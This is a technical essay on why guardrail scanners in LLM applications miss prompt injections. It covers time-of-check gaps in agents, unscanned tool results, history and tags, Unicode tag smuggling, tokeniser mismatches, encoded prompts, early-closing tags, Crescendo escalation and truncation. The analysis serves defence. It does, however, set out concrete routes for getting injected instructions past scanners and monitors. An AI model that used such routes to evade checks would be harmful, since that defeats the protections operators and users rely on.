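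Two studies have measured TOCTOU flaws in software that uses language models. Both examine the actions of agents, and neither tests a text scanner.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that call one tool to read something and a later tool to act on it. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting in it, assuming nobody else has taken the hour in the meantime. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test set with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. They removed the tasks designed to test prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls. They then checked the correct sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks by hand, and labelled 56 of the tasks vulnerable because a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one.

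These labels show how common the opportunity is, but not whether an attack would succeed or whether anyone in a real office could make the change.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest that the effect was small because the requests were so specific that the agent had little choice of plan.

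The second is a monitor that watches the agent's tool calls and stops it when it is about to complete a risky pair. To prepare the monitor, Lilienthal and Hong gave GPT-4o the tool descriptions and asked it to label every pair that could form a vulnerable check and use. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the test set's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned itself. It scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's own on a measure of how well it separated vulnerable sequences from safe ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the poor result to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, whereas their own labelling also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

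The third defence, tool fusing, combines a risky pair of tools into one, so the agent doesn't call the model between them. In the messaging environment, it cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences in place, the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

On 66 tasks, that last improvement amounts to about three runs, which is too few to say much about how well the combination would work elsewhere. The evaluation also doesn't explain why only 12% of completed runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. The reduction in the gap is much larger and easier to interpret, although 0.08 seconds is still thousands of times longer than the gaps Watson exploited. The experiments mainly used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. A newer model might label the tools better, but it would still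 lack the context that Lilienthal and Hong say the monitor needed.

Most of these numbers don't transfer to text scans. The proportion of vulnerable tasks reflects how often office work involves reading something and then acting on it. A chatbot that scans fixed strings and sends them would have no such vulnerable cases, while an application that scans web addresses for the provider to fetch could have one in every request. The length of the gap doesn't transfer either, because an agent spends most of the time between two tool calls waiting for the model to decide what to do next. The delay between a scan and a model call comes from the rest of the application, such as a search for documents.

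The remedy transfers better. Tool fusing shortens the gap between the check and the use by bringing them together. An application that downloads a page once for both scanning and sending goes further, because it removes the second lookup. The results also apply more directly when an agent uses a scanner. If the shop's refund agent scans a courier's note and later calls a tool that opens the note again, it makes the same pair of dependent calls that Lilienthal and Hong studied.

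Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found a similar problem within a single step of an agent's work. A browser agent looks at a web page, asks a model what to do, and then clicks or types. The model may take several seconds to answer, and the page can change meanwhile. On the Forbes home page, an advertisement loaded over part of the area where a reader would click to continue, so an agent that had already chosen its target could click the advertisement instead.

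They express the condition for a flaw in terms of the page at the time of the check, *s_c*, the page at the time of use, *s_u*, and the action *a*:

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*)

Bind gives the button or value that an action refers to on a particular page. A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs only if the page changes in a way that alters what the action refers to. A new advertisement at the bottom of the page changes the page but not the action's button or value, so it does no harm.

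The researchers ran ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout, some changed a value such as a price, and some contained a code that expired. All ten agents failed when values changed or codes expired. In one test, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. Three agents resisted the layout changes because they identified a button by its place in the page's underlying code, while the other seven relied on its position on the screen.

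The three more resistant agents clicked the right button even after it had moved, but they still bought the ticket at the wrong price. Similarly, a permanent identifier for a shared document ensures that the application opens the right document, but its author can still change the text. The application can rely on an earlier verdict only if it identifies the exact version that was scanned.

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence that records changes to the page while the model is deciding, and cancels the action if there are any. They tested it on one of the vulnerable agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the defence, and none did with it. A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which is consistent with the small effect of rewriting requests in the earlier study. The model can't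 account for a change that happens after it has received the page.

The defence cut the gap between the final check and the click from roughly ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know when the model will finish would find it hard to exploit such a short gap. They don't claim to have closed it, since browsers can't check a page and click on it in one indivisible operation. The defence can also interrupt the agent when a page changes for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement.

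An application that sends text to a model can usually copy a page, scan the copy and send that same copy, so later changes to the original don't affect the call. A browser agent lacks this protection because it has to act on a live page that someone else controls. It can only check again and act quickly.

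## Which parts of the request does the scan miss?

A scan can leave most of the request unchecked even if nothing changes before the call. Suppose the recruiters' assistant sends a final request of 10,000 characters:

| Part of the final request | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,000 | 10% |
| Conversation history | 2,000 | 20% |
| Retrieved documents | 6,600 | 66% |
| User message | 400 | 4% |

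Coverage is the share of the final request that the scanner inspected. If the application scans only the recruiter's message, coverage is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. Scanning the documents as well would raise it to 70%. The coverage field in ApplyGuardrail could show 100% in both cases, since it counts only the text submitted to it.

The percentage doesn't show how risky the unscanned text is. Here, an employee typed the 4% that the scanner checked, while the unscanned documents included CVs written by job candidates. If the company could run only one scan, it should scan the documents.

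### Documents and tool results

The support wrapper's first scan runs before the search, so it can't cover the help articles or the order record. A second scan, after the search and before the call, would cover both. An agent should also scan each tool result before it goes back to the model.

A scan built into the model call can also miss parts of the request. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail built into Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations, doesn't check tool results, tool definitions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool. The guardrail would check a help article that the application sent as ordinary message text, but not the same article if it arrived as the result of a search tool. A team that turns its chatbot into an agent by making the document search a tool could therefore lose the check on those documents without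 changing any of its rules. To restore it, the application can send each tool result to ApplyGuardrail or InvokeGuardrailChecks, which it can call at any point.

LiteLLM's gateway, which calls AWS's scanner separately from the model, checks tool results by default but not tool calls or definitions. Developers can turn on scanning for both. Scanning definitions adds one scan for each tool that has a description, so an agent with 30 such tools would need 30 more scans per request. Since definitions rarely change, an application could instead scan each one when it first receives it and again whenever the text changes.

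These scans are still useful when the main model is capable. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages containing injections, both by asking them to detect the attack and by giving them a task to carry out. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it flagged the same injection in the detection test.

### Conversation history

Developers often leave the conversation history out of the scan because each user message passed when it was new. But the history can also contain tool results and model replies that were never scanned. A message that passed earlier might also fail now because the scanner has changed. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters.

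Scanning the whole history at every turn causes a different problem, because one message about a blocked topic can get later, unrelated messages blocked too. HKU SPACE's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a repost of advice by AWS staff, gives the example of a guardrail that blocks any discussion of bananas. A customer asks whether the shop sells bananas and is refused. She then asks to book a flight, and the guardrail blocks that too because "bananas" is still in the history. The AWS staff recommend scanning only the latest message or a few recent turns.

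Their sample code follows this advice but keeps the question about bananas in the history, outside the part that the guardrail checks. The model therefore receives the blocked question with the customer's next message. This is harmless with bananas, but an attacker's blocked instruction could reach the model in the same way. A better fix is to keep blocked messages out of the history or replace them with a placeholder, so that the application can scan the whole history without an old message causing it to block the customer's later ones. The support wrapper already keeps blocked messages out, because it returns a refusal before the line that saves the turn.

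LiteLLM can check the conversation history without rescanning all of it. After text passes a scan, LiteLLM stores a hash of each piece, a short code calculated from the content. On the next turn, it recalculates the hashes and scans only the pieces whose hashes don't match a stored one. It scans an edited message again because the edit changes the hash. The stored hashes expire after 24 hours by default, and LiteLLM advises against this method for rules that must be applied to new and earlier text together.

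An attacker can split an instruction across turns. In an attack called Crescendo, the user starts with harmless requests and escalates gradually, so that no single message looks unsafe. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must therefore consider the conversation history. Hashing or scanning only the latest message would not do this.

A scanner can miss an attack even when it receives the whole conversation. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) took a set of small classifiers trained on single messages and tested them on 2,400 conversations. When the classifiers received each conversation as one text, the best reported F1 score was 0.704. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Roughly half the conversations were attacks,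 so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored about 0.67. The researchers cut long conversations to fit the classifiers' length limit, which may have removed parts of some attacks.

There is also disagreement about how much these attacks depend on gradual escalation. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues which found that attacks over several turns work about as well as repeated attempts at a single-turn attack. The study describes the chance of success after *k* attempts as

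*S(k)* = *A* − *B*e^(−*ck*)

where *A* is the highest success rate that repetition can reach, *B* is the gap between that rate and the starting point, and *c* sets how quickly the gap closes. If most attackers simply keep trying, an application can catch many of them by counting suspicious messages in each conversation. The count wouldn't detect Crescendo, whose messages all look harmless. An application that faces both kinds of attacker could keep a count and also scan the last few turns together.

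### Attachments and images

A scanner may support fewer file types than the model. When LiteLLM uses AWS's scanner before or during a call, it handles attachments as follows:

| Attachment | What the gateway does by default |
|---|---|
| PNG or JPEG image included in the request, within the size limits | scans the image |
| Document supplied as text | scans the text |
| PDF, audio, video, GIF or WebP file | rejects the request |
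| Image supplied as a web address | rejects the request |

Rejecting these requests is safe but inconvenient for a recruiting team, because most CVs are PDFs. LiteLLM has a setting that lets such files through unscanned. If the team turns it on, the gateway still checks a PDF's name and title but not its contents, where a candidate would hide an instruction.

The team can avoid this choice by extracting the text from each CV, scanning it, and sending the model that text instead of the PDF. If the layout matters, the application can convert the pages to PNG images and have the scanner check those. It should then send the model those images instead of the PDF, which may contain text that the conversion left out.

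### Text that the application alters after the scan

Sometimes the application scans the right text but sends a different version to the model. In the simplest case, the scanner returns a redacted copy and the application sends the original anyway. This can happen with a gateway as well as a hand-written wrapper. LiteLLM, for example, sends the masked text only if it is set to scan before the call and masking is turned on. A developer can test this by sending a made-up card number and checking whether it is masked in the request that leaves the gateway.

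When a long conversation no longer fits in the context window, many applications ask a model to summarise the older turns. The summary is new text that the scan has not checked. If the older turns included a CV with a hidden instruction, the model may have paraphrased that instruction in the summary, and the application may then place the summary among its own instructions.

Cutting old messages can change what the remaining text means, even though it adds nothing. Suppose a customer asks whether an email is a scam and pastes it into the chat. If the application cuts her question and keeps the email, the model receives the scammer's request as if it were hers. The application should finish all its summarising and cutting before it scans the text.

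The same applies to format changes, such as converting a web page to Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and links. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the Markdown version kept every injection in full, but detection rates fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that tried to change the model's role, preferences or view of its tools. They fell by only about four points for attacks that openly told the model to ignore earlier instructions. A scan result for the original page is therefore weak evidence about the converted one, and vice versa.

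Retries are easy to overlook because they run only when something goes wrong. If the main model is unavailable, the application may send the request to another company's model. That model may have a smaller context window or expect a different message format, so the retry code has to assemble the request again. If it starts from the customer's original message, the second provider receives the card number that the scanner removed. If it repeats the document search, it may add unscanned articles.

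To avoid sending unscanned text when a request is retried with a second model, the retry code should start from the scanned text, and the application should scan the new request if any of its content differs. The company also needs to check whether its rules apply to the second model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains that administrators can include or exclude specific models when they require a guardrail across an account.

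### Scanning only tagged text

Some scanners let developers mark the parts of a request to inspect. Developers may do this because their own instructions can look like an attack. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank that tells the model it is a banking assistant and a user who tells the model it is a chemistry expert. Both instructions assign the model a role, so a filter that checked the whole prompt could flag the bank's own. If the bank puts tags around the user's message, the filter examines only that message.

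AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* adds that tags save money and time. The effect of the tags depends on which Bedrock interface the application uses:

| Interface | If the request has no tags | If the user's message has a tag |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel | checks the whole prompt, except for prompt attacks | checks only the tagged text |
| Converse | checks the text of all messages, but not the system instructions | checks only the tagged text |

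With InvokeModel, a developer who forgets the tags gets no protection from prompt attacks, even if the prompt-attack filter is on. With Converse, adding a tag can reduce how much of the request the guardrail checks. If the recruiters' assistant sends its history and documents as message text, the guardrail checks 90% of the request when nothing is tagged, but only 4% once the developer tags the recruiter's message.

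In AWS's example for Converse, the request consists of an untagged instruction of 33 characters and a tagged question of 39, and the guardrail reports checking 39 of the 72 characters. Because this scan is part of the model call, its total includes the text it skipped. On the same page, AWS warns that the guardrail skips untagged text entirely, but later describes a word filter that still checks it. A developer can find out which is true by putting a forbidden word outside the tags and seeing whether the guardrail reacts.

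Tags depend on the developer's judgement about which text to trust, and that judgement can go out of date. A help centre may start with articles by the shop's staff and later add comments from customers. A colleague may add a field to the prompt, such as the courier's note, without knowing about the tags. In both cases, untrusted text reaches the model unscanned, and the application gives no error. The developer should tag everything that an outsider could have written or edited, including documents, and review the tags whenever the prompt changes.

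An attacker may also try to close the tagged area early. InvokeModel marks this area with text tags that end in a suffix the developer chooses. If the suffix never changes, a user who learns it can write a closing tag in the message, and the rest of the message isn't scanned. AWS recommends using a new random suffix for every request so that users can't predict it.

A company can also stop relying on tags. In its account-wide settings, AWS offers a "Comprehensive" option, which ignores tags and checks everything, and a "Selective" option, which follows them. AWS describes "Comprehensive" as the safer default when a company doesn't want to depend on developers to tag the right text. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), the documentation for a preview version, also tells administrators to ignore tags so that teams can't bypass the guardrail.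 But the sample policy directly below this advice follows the tags, so an administrator who copied it would still let teams bypass the guardrail.

Libraries can add tags automatically. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig* describes a setting, off by default, that tags only the latest user message containing text or an image and skips any later tool results. With the setting on, if an agent took ten steps to answer one question, the guardrail would check that same question at each step but not the new tool results.

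### Scans that run only for the first agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library for building agents, including workflows in which one agent hands a conversation to another. Developers attach an input guardrail to a particular agent, but the guardrail runs only if that agent is first in the workflow, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*.

Suppose the shop has a reception agent that passes refund requests to a refund agent. The developer attaches a strict input guardrail to the refund agent because it can make payments. When a customer starts with the reception agent, this guardrail doesn't run. OpenAI's reason is that input guardrails are meant for user input, which normally enters through the first agent. But the refund agent may also receive text that the reception agent collected, such as the courier's note.

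If developers moved the guardrail to the reception agent, it would check the customer's message but not the note. To check the note, they can use the SDK's tool guardrails, which are attached to a tool and run every time an agent uses it. A tool guardrail can check either the arguments before the tool runs or the result afterwards. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the side effect, here the payment tool.

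Tool guardrails work only with function tools, which the developer defines in code. They don't run on tools that OpenAI hosts, or on the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI suggests having a person approve actions such as shell commands. Approval can stop a dangerous command, but it doesn't check the text that an approved command returns to the model. The developer could write a function tool that runs the command and attach a guardrail to that tool.

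### The case against scanning everything

Scanning all 10,000 characters in the recruiters' example means processing 25 times as much text as scanning the message alone. AWS charges by the amount of text and the number of safeguards, so scanning more of the request costs more. Long conversations add to the cost if the application scans the whole conversation at every turn. With ten turns of equal length, it scans 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns' worth of text instead of 10.

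Coding assistants are an extreme case, because they resend instructions, tool definitions and earlier code at every turn. HKU SPACE's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, another AWS repost, says that coding assistants' replies run from 5,000 to more than 50,000 characters, compared with 100 to 500 for an ordinary chatbot. It says that scanning every piece of such a reply as the model writes it is out of proportion to the safety gained.

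Much of this overhead comes from scanning the same text repeatedly, which LiteLLM's hashes avoid. Another option is to compress the conversation before scanning it. *Peak + Accumulation* cites a method that used 94.6% fewer tokens this way and still caught 93.8% of attacks. But the model still receives the full conversation, so the scanner never checks the exact text that the application sends.

False alarms are a more serious objection because they can make an agent unusable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the outputs, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks. The second figure is higher because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. With three independent outputs, for example, the chance of at least one false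 alarm would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Other detectors in the same test flagged almost nothing. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of outputs and would have stopped 3% of tasks, while Horizon-Labs flagged none. The false alarm rate on tool outputs therefore depends heavily on the detector, and tests on ordinary text don't reveal it. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. But a low false alarm rate isn't enough to recommend a detector. Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of the AgentDojo outputs but missed more than 90% of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' comparison.

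The results for retrieved documents and complete defences are also mixed. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly where the text read like instructions, as documentation of system commands can. A filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) caught 99.5% of attacks on AgentDojo with no false alarms, though the paper's full title includes the question of whether the field needs stronger benchmarks. However, the filter also increased the average output from 303 tokens to 1,675.

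Putting everything into one scan can also make a scanner miss harmful text. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five language-model scanners 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages on related subjects. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4, a scanner from Meta, 24% of verdicts changed. Adding just one passage caused most of the effect, and neither a higher reasoning setting nor a warning about the added context reduced it much.

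These tests suggest that an application should scan the user's message and each document separately instead of joining them into one long text, although the tests covered harmful questions rather than prompt injection. The application can skip its own fixed instructions, which it controls, and unchanged text that has already passed under the same rules. This avoids much of the scanning work and some of the false alarms while still scanning the CVs. Separate scans can't find an instruction that an attacker has split between two documents, so an application that accepts several files from the same person should also scan those files together.

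## Can the scanner and the model read the same text differently?

A scanner and a model can receive the same bytes and still work with different text. Suppose the recruiters' assistant scans a whole CV and then sends the same copy to the model. Each program turns the bytes into characters and the characters into tokens, and the two may do so differently. If the scanner drops a word or splits it into pieces it doesn't recognise, the model may still read the word. The CV would pass the scan, and a comparison of the two copies would show no difference.

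This is a mismatch and not a race, because nothing changes between the scan and the call.

### Two older versions of the problem

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described the same problem in network monitors. These monitors copy packets, the small units that computers divide messages into, as they cross a network, and search them for signs of an attack. A packet does harm only if the receiving machine accepts it, so the monitor has to predict whether the machine will. In the late 1990s, most operating systems discarded a packet if its checksum, a number used to detect damage, was wrong, but some older systems might accept it. A machine that had run out of memory would discard even a valid packet, and the monitor had no easy way to detect this.

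Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker could exploit a monitor that wrongly predicts which data a machine will accept. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the machine discards, so the monitor's version of the message contains extra data that can break up the phrase it is searching for. In an evasion attack, the machine accepts data that the monitor has ignored. They tested four of the most popular monitoring products, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks.

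Similarly, a text scanner is useful only if it predicts how a much larger model will read the text. The network monitor had only copies of the packets and couldn't alter what the machine received, but an application that scans text decides what to send. It can first rewrite the text in a form that leaves less room for different readings.

Security engineers call this a canonical form, a single agreed representation for all equivalent spellings and encodings. It works only if the application creates it before the check. MITRE's *CWE-180* (2006) describes software that does these steps in the wrong order. In its example, a program accepts a file path only if it begins with `/safe_dir/`, then converts the path to canonical form. A user submits `/safe_dir/../`, where the two dots mean "go up one level". The path passes the check, and the conversion then turns it into `/`, the top of the file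 system. The developer can fix this by converting the path first, then checking and using the converted path.

*CWE-181* (MITRE, 2006) describes a related weakness, in which software checks data before filtering it. In its example, a script checks a directory name for forbidden sequences, then deletes any tildes. Deleting a character joins the text on either side, which can create a sequence the check would have rejected. An application has the same weakness if it strips unusual characters from a web page after scanning the page.

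### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard behind almost all modern text, gives each character a number, and different sequences of numbers can produce the same word on the screen. The é in "résumé", for example, can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent. Letters from different alphabets can also look identical, as the Latin and Cyrillic letters a do in most fonts. A pattern rule written for one sequence won't match the others, and a small classifier may have been trained on too few of the variants to recognize them as the same word. A large model has usually been trained on enough irregular text to work out the intended word.

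Other characters have no visible shape. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes tag characters, which Unicode's designers intended as invisible language markers. They now help form the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Many models can read words written in these characters, although a person looking at the screen sees nothing. In AWS's scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and the assistant also follows an instruction hidden in the email to delete the inbox. AWS found in its tests that models and the programming environments around them can interpret the same characters very differently.

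Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* reports that the security researcher Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the technique in January 2024. It adds that monitoring systems that don't handle Unicode properly may also miss such text. The underlying weakness is older, and CERT CVE's *CWE-180*, a Croatian copy of MITRE's entry, links it to known attack patterns based on alternative encodings and Unicode.

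The fix is to normalise the text before the scan and send the normalised copy to the model. The mildest of Unicode's standard methods, NFC, gives each accented letter a single representation and does almost no harm. A stronger one, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. However, it removes superscripts from units and formulas, turning "20 m²" into "20 m2", so it suits a customer's chat message better than an engineer's CV.

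Neither method merges the Latin a with the Cyrillic one, because they are different letters. Unicode publishes a separate list of look-alikes, but using it to rewrite every message would corrupt ordinary Russian and Greek. It's better to use the list only to make an extra copy for the scanner, with the look-alikes replaced. The application scans both the normalised text and this copy, and sends the normalised text only if both pass. This avoids corrupting the customer's text but doubles the number of scans. The application can run fewer scans by making the copy only when a single word mixes alphabets, which is rare in ordinary writing. It would then miss a word written entirely in look-alikes from one other alphabet.

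Invisible characters need similar care. AWS provides code that removes tag characters, but warns that one pass isn't enough in Java because leftover fragments can combine into a new hidden character, so the function has to repeat until the text stops changing. One pass is enough in Python, which stores characters differently. AWS reports that the model may receive some regional flag emojis as plain black flags, which is a small drawback.

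Removing every invisible character would do more damage. Persian uses one to keep neighbouring letters from joining within a word, and several Indian scripts use similar characters to control the shape of letters. A recruiting service that deleted them all would misspell words in CVs written in these languages. The application should remove only the ranges its users don't need. Its developers should then test whether the scanner still recognises a forbidden word with one of the remaining characters inside it.

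AWS also suggests a guardrail rule that treats tag characters as a forbidden topic. This rule blocks the message instead of cleaning it, so a customer who ended a complaint with a Scottish flag emoji, which contains tag characters, could get a refusal.

Normalisation also affects redaction when a scanner, such as InvokeGuardrailChecks, returns only the position of a card number. If the application scans a cleaned copy but redacts the original, each character removed before the card number shifts its position, and part of the number may remain visible. The same error can occur without cleaning if two programs count characters differently. Java counts most emojis as two characters and Python counts them as one, so one emoji before the card number could leave a digit exposed. The application should apply the positions to the text it scanned, and test redaction on a message that contains an emoji.

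### Different tokenisers

Even when the scanner and the model receive the same characters, each uses its own tokeniser to split them into tokens. One tokeniser may keep a long word as a single token, while another splits it into four. A classifier learns to recognise attacks from the tokens its own tokeniser produces.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the vocabularies of DeBERTa and Llama Guard 3. DeBERTa is a family of small language models on which developers have built many scanners, including Prompt Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 is a much larger scanner. Leong took 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens and counted how many Llama Guard tokens the same text required. On average, it required 1.73 times as many, so 20 tokens became about 35. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary sentences, because random sequences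 are mostly nonsense.

This difference can lead an application to send the scanner pieces of text that are too long. Suppose the application divides a document into pieces of 512 tokens, counted with one tokeniser, and the scanner accepts at most 512 tokens but uses a tokeniser that produces 1.73 times as many from the same text. Each piece would then be about 886 tokens long by the scanner's count. If the scanner cut off the excess, it would read only 58% of the document, even though it had received every piece. The application should therefore count tokens with the scanner's tokeniser.

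Text that someone has altered to confuse the tokeniser is harder to deal with. Unusual spacing or spelling can split a familiar word into fragments that the classifier has never associated with an attack, while the main model still interprets the sentence correctly. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation, Meta modified the tokeniser in Prompt Guard 2 to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. The model card doesn't report how much this change helped, so a developer would need to test the scanner on altered versions of text that it normally flags.

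Another repair is to add a second scanner that reads the text differently. Leong tested this idea with 49 texts that an automated attack had altered until a DeBERTa scanner passed them. Leong caught 37 of them by looking for a large difference between that scanner's score and Llama Guard's. Leong suggests the scanners' different tokenisers may help explain why an attack on one often fails on the other, but didn't test this. A different tokeniser may not be necessary, because the comparison caught 46 of the 49 when the second scanner came from the same DeBERTa base model as the first.

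These results support using a second scanner, at least against an attacker who has prepared for only one. They don't show that a developer should choose that scanner for its tokeniser. A second scanner adds computation, and it adds false positives if the application blocks any text that either scanner flags.

A developer could in principle avoid the difference by choosing a scanner with the same tokeniser as the main model. Some open models have scanners from the same family that make this possible, but these scanners are often large and slow. They also tie the application to one model family, when a main reason for separating the scan was to be able to change models. Developers who use a hosted model may not have access to its exact tokeniser.

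### Encoded text that only the model decodes

An encoding represents text in another set of symbols, and anyone who knows the rules can reverse it. Base64, for example, represents data with letters, digits and a few signs so that it can pass through systems designed for plain text. Email programs routinely use it for attachments. Large models have learnt from their training data to read common encodings, but a small classifier may process the same text as a meaningless string.

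The classifier may give such a string a very low attack probability. *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, one developer's notes on retraining Prompt Guard 2, reports that the original classifier's misses included disguised and encoded attacks, and that nearly all its misses received an attack probability between 0.002 and 0.014. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 wouldn't catch these attacks, and a threshold low enough to catch them would probably flag many harmless messages too. In August 2026, Townsend reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had used encrypted instructions to get past both systems' safeguards.

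The fix depends on where the decoding happens. If the application decodes the text, it should do so before scanning. For instance, an assistant that reads emailed job applications for recruiters should decode each message first and scan the readable text. If an agent's tool opens or converts a file, the application should scan the result even if it has already scanned the file. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) states the general principle that decoded or transformed content should remain untrusted until a classifier has checked it again.

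MITRE also advises against decoding the same input twice. If the scanner checks a decoded message and a later component decodes it again, the second decoding may reveal text that the scanner never examined. Decoding twice can also damage harmless data. In a web address, `50%25` decodes to `50%`, and decoding that result again may cause an error or remove characters that belong in the text.

This rule is compatible with AWS's advice to remove hidden characters repeatedly, because the application does that before the scan and sends the final result. The danger in MITRE's case is that the text changes after the check. An application that expects several layers of encoding can decode them before scanning, up to a fixed limit, and reject text that still looks encoded at that limit.

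When the model decodes a passage itself, it does so within the calculation that produces the reply, so the application has no decoded text to scan until the reply appears. In *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS accepts this limit and recommends letting encoded text through to the model and scanning the reply. Users can combine encodings or mix them with normal text, and AWS argues that trying to decode every variation would take too much computation and cause false alarms on product codes, technical documents and programming examples.

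A user can ask the model to encode its reply, which would hide the content from the second scan as well. AWS therefore adds a filter for such requests. For organisations that need stricter control, it describes a rule that blocks encoded text in both prompts and replies.

AWS's argument works well for a chatbot whose main risk is harmful content in the reply. If the customer receives only text, and the application scans all of it first, the encoding of her question matters less. The argument works less well for an agent that can issue refunds, because the payment would go out before the application scanned the final reply.

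A narrower rule is better for untrusted documents that an agent reads. A CV rarely needs a long encoded string, so the application can search for strings above a certain length that look encoded, try the common encodings, and scan any readable text that results. If it can't decode a string, it should either remove the string and scan the text again, or refer the document to a person. Short order numbers and product codes would fall below the length limit. The rule would still produce false alarms for a software company's support assistant, because customers paste logs and code that legitimately contain long encoded strings.

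The application should use a decoded copy only for the scan, or send it to the model in place of the encoded original. Sending both versions repeats the passage and makes the prompt longer.

### Scanners that stop before the end

A small scanner often accepts only a few hundred tokens, while the main model may accept a million. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives a limit of 512 tokens for its classifier. If the recruiters' assistant assembles a prompt of 6,000 tokens and the scanner truncates it, discarding everything after the limit, the scanner reads about 8.5% of the prompt. It still returns an ordinary score, even though the application sent it the full prompt.

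Leong's study shows how easily truncation can go unnoticed. Part of it tested scanners on 300 long texts, each with a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end of harmless material. The texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, but the test software cut each one to its first 1,000 characters. For the 200 texts with the passage in the middle or at the end, the scanners received only the harmless material. They still produced scores, and the test ran without an error. Leong discloses the problem and says this part of the study measures detection of the surrounding material.

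A developer can test for the same fault by placing a harmless forbidden word at the end of a long document and checking whether the scanner finds it. The application should also record how many tokens the scanner processed and treat a scan that reached the limit as incomplete.

Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments, often called windows, and scanning them in parallel. A 6,000-token prompt fills 11 windows of 512 tokens and leaves 368 tokens for a twelfth. The application then takes the highest score, so one suspicious window is enough to block the prompt.

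A sentence split between two windows may look harmless in each. To prevent this, the application can start a new window every 256 tokens, so that each overlaps the next by half. Any passage of up to 256 tokens then falls entirely within one window. The table shows the delay for the 6,000-token prompt, calculated from the times that hipocap's copy of the model card gives for a full window on an A100, a data-centre processor.

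| Method | Windows | Larger classifier (86M), one at a time | Smaller classifier (22M), one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate | 1 | 0.09 s | 0.02 s |
| Separate windows | 12 | 1.1 s | 0.23 s |
| Windows that overlap by half | 23 | 2.1 s | 0.44 s |

If the company has enough hardware to scan all the windows at once, the delay approaches that of a single window, though the amount of computation stays the same. Delay is therefore a weak reason to truncate, especially with the smaller classifier.

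False positives accumulate across windows, as they do across an agent's tool outputs. If the scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it would flag about 11% of harmless prompts with 12 windows (1 − 0.99¹²). The application could raise the threshold for long prompts, but it would then miss more attacks. A developer should measure errors on whole documents of realistic length, since a test on short messages would greatly overstate the scanner's precision.

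The scanner also judges each window without the rest of the text, while the model reads all 6,000 tokens together and can connect a remark on the first page with another on the last. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that such scanners can miss harmful content spread across a long prompt. Overlapping the windows doesn't solve this, because it only helps with passages short enough to fit in one window.

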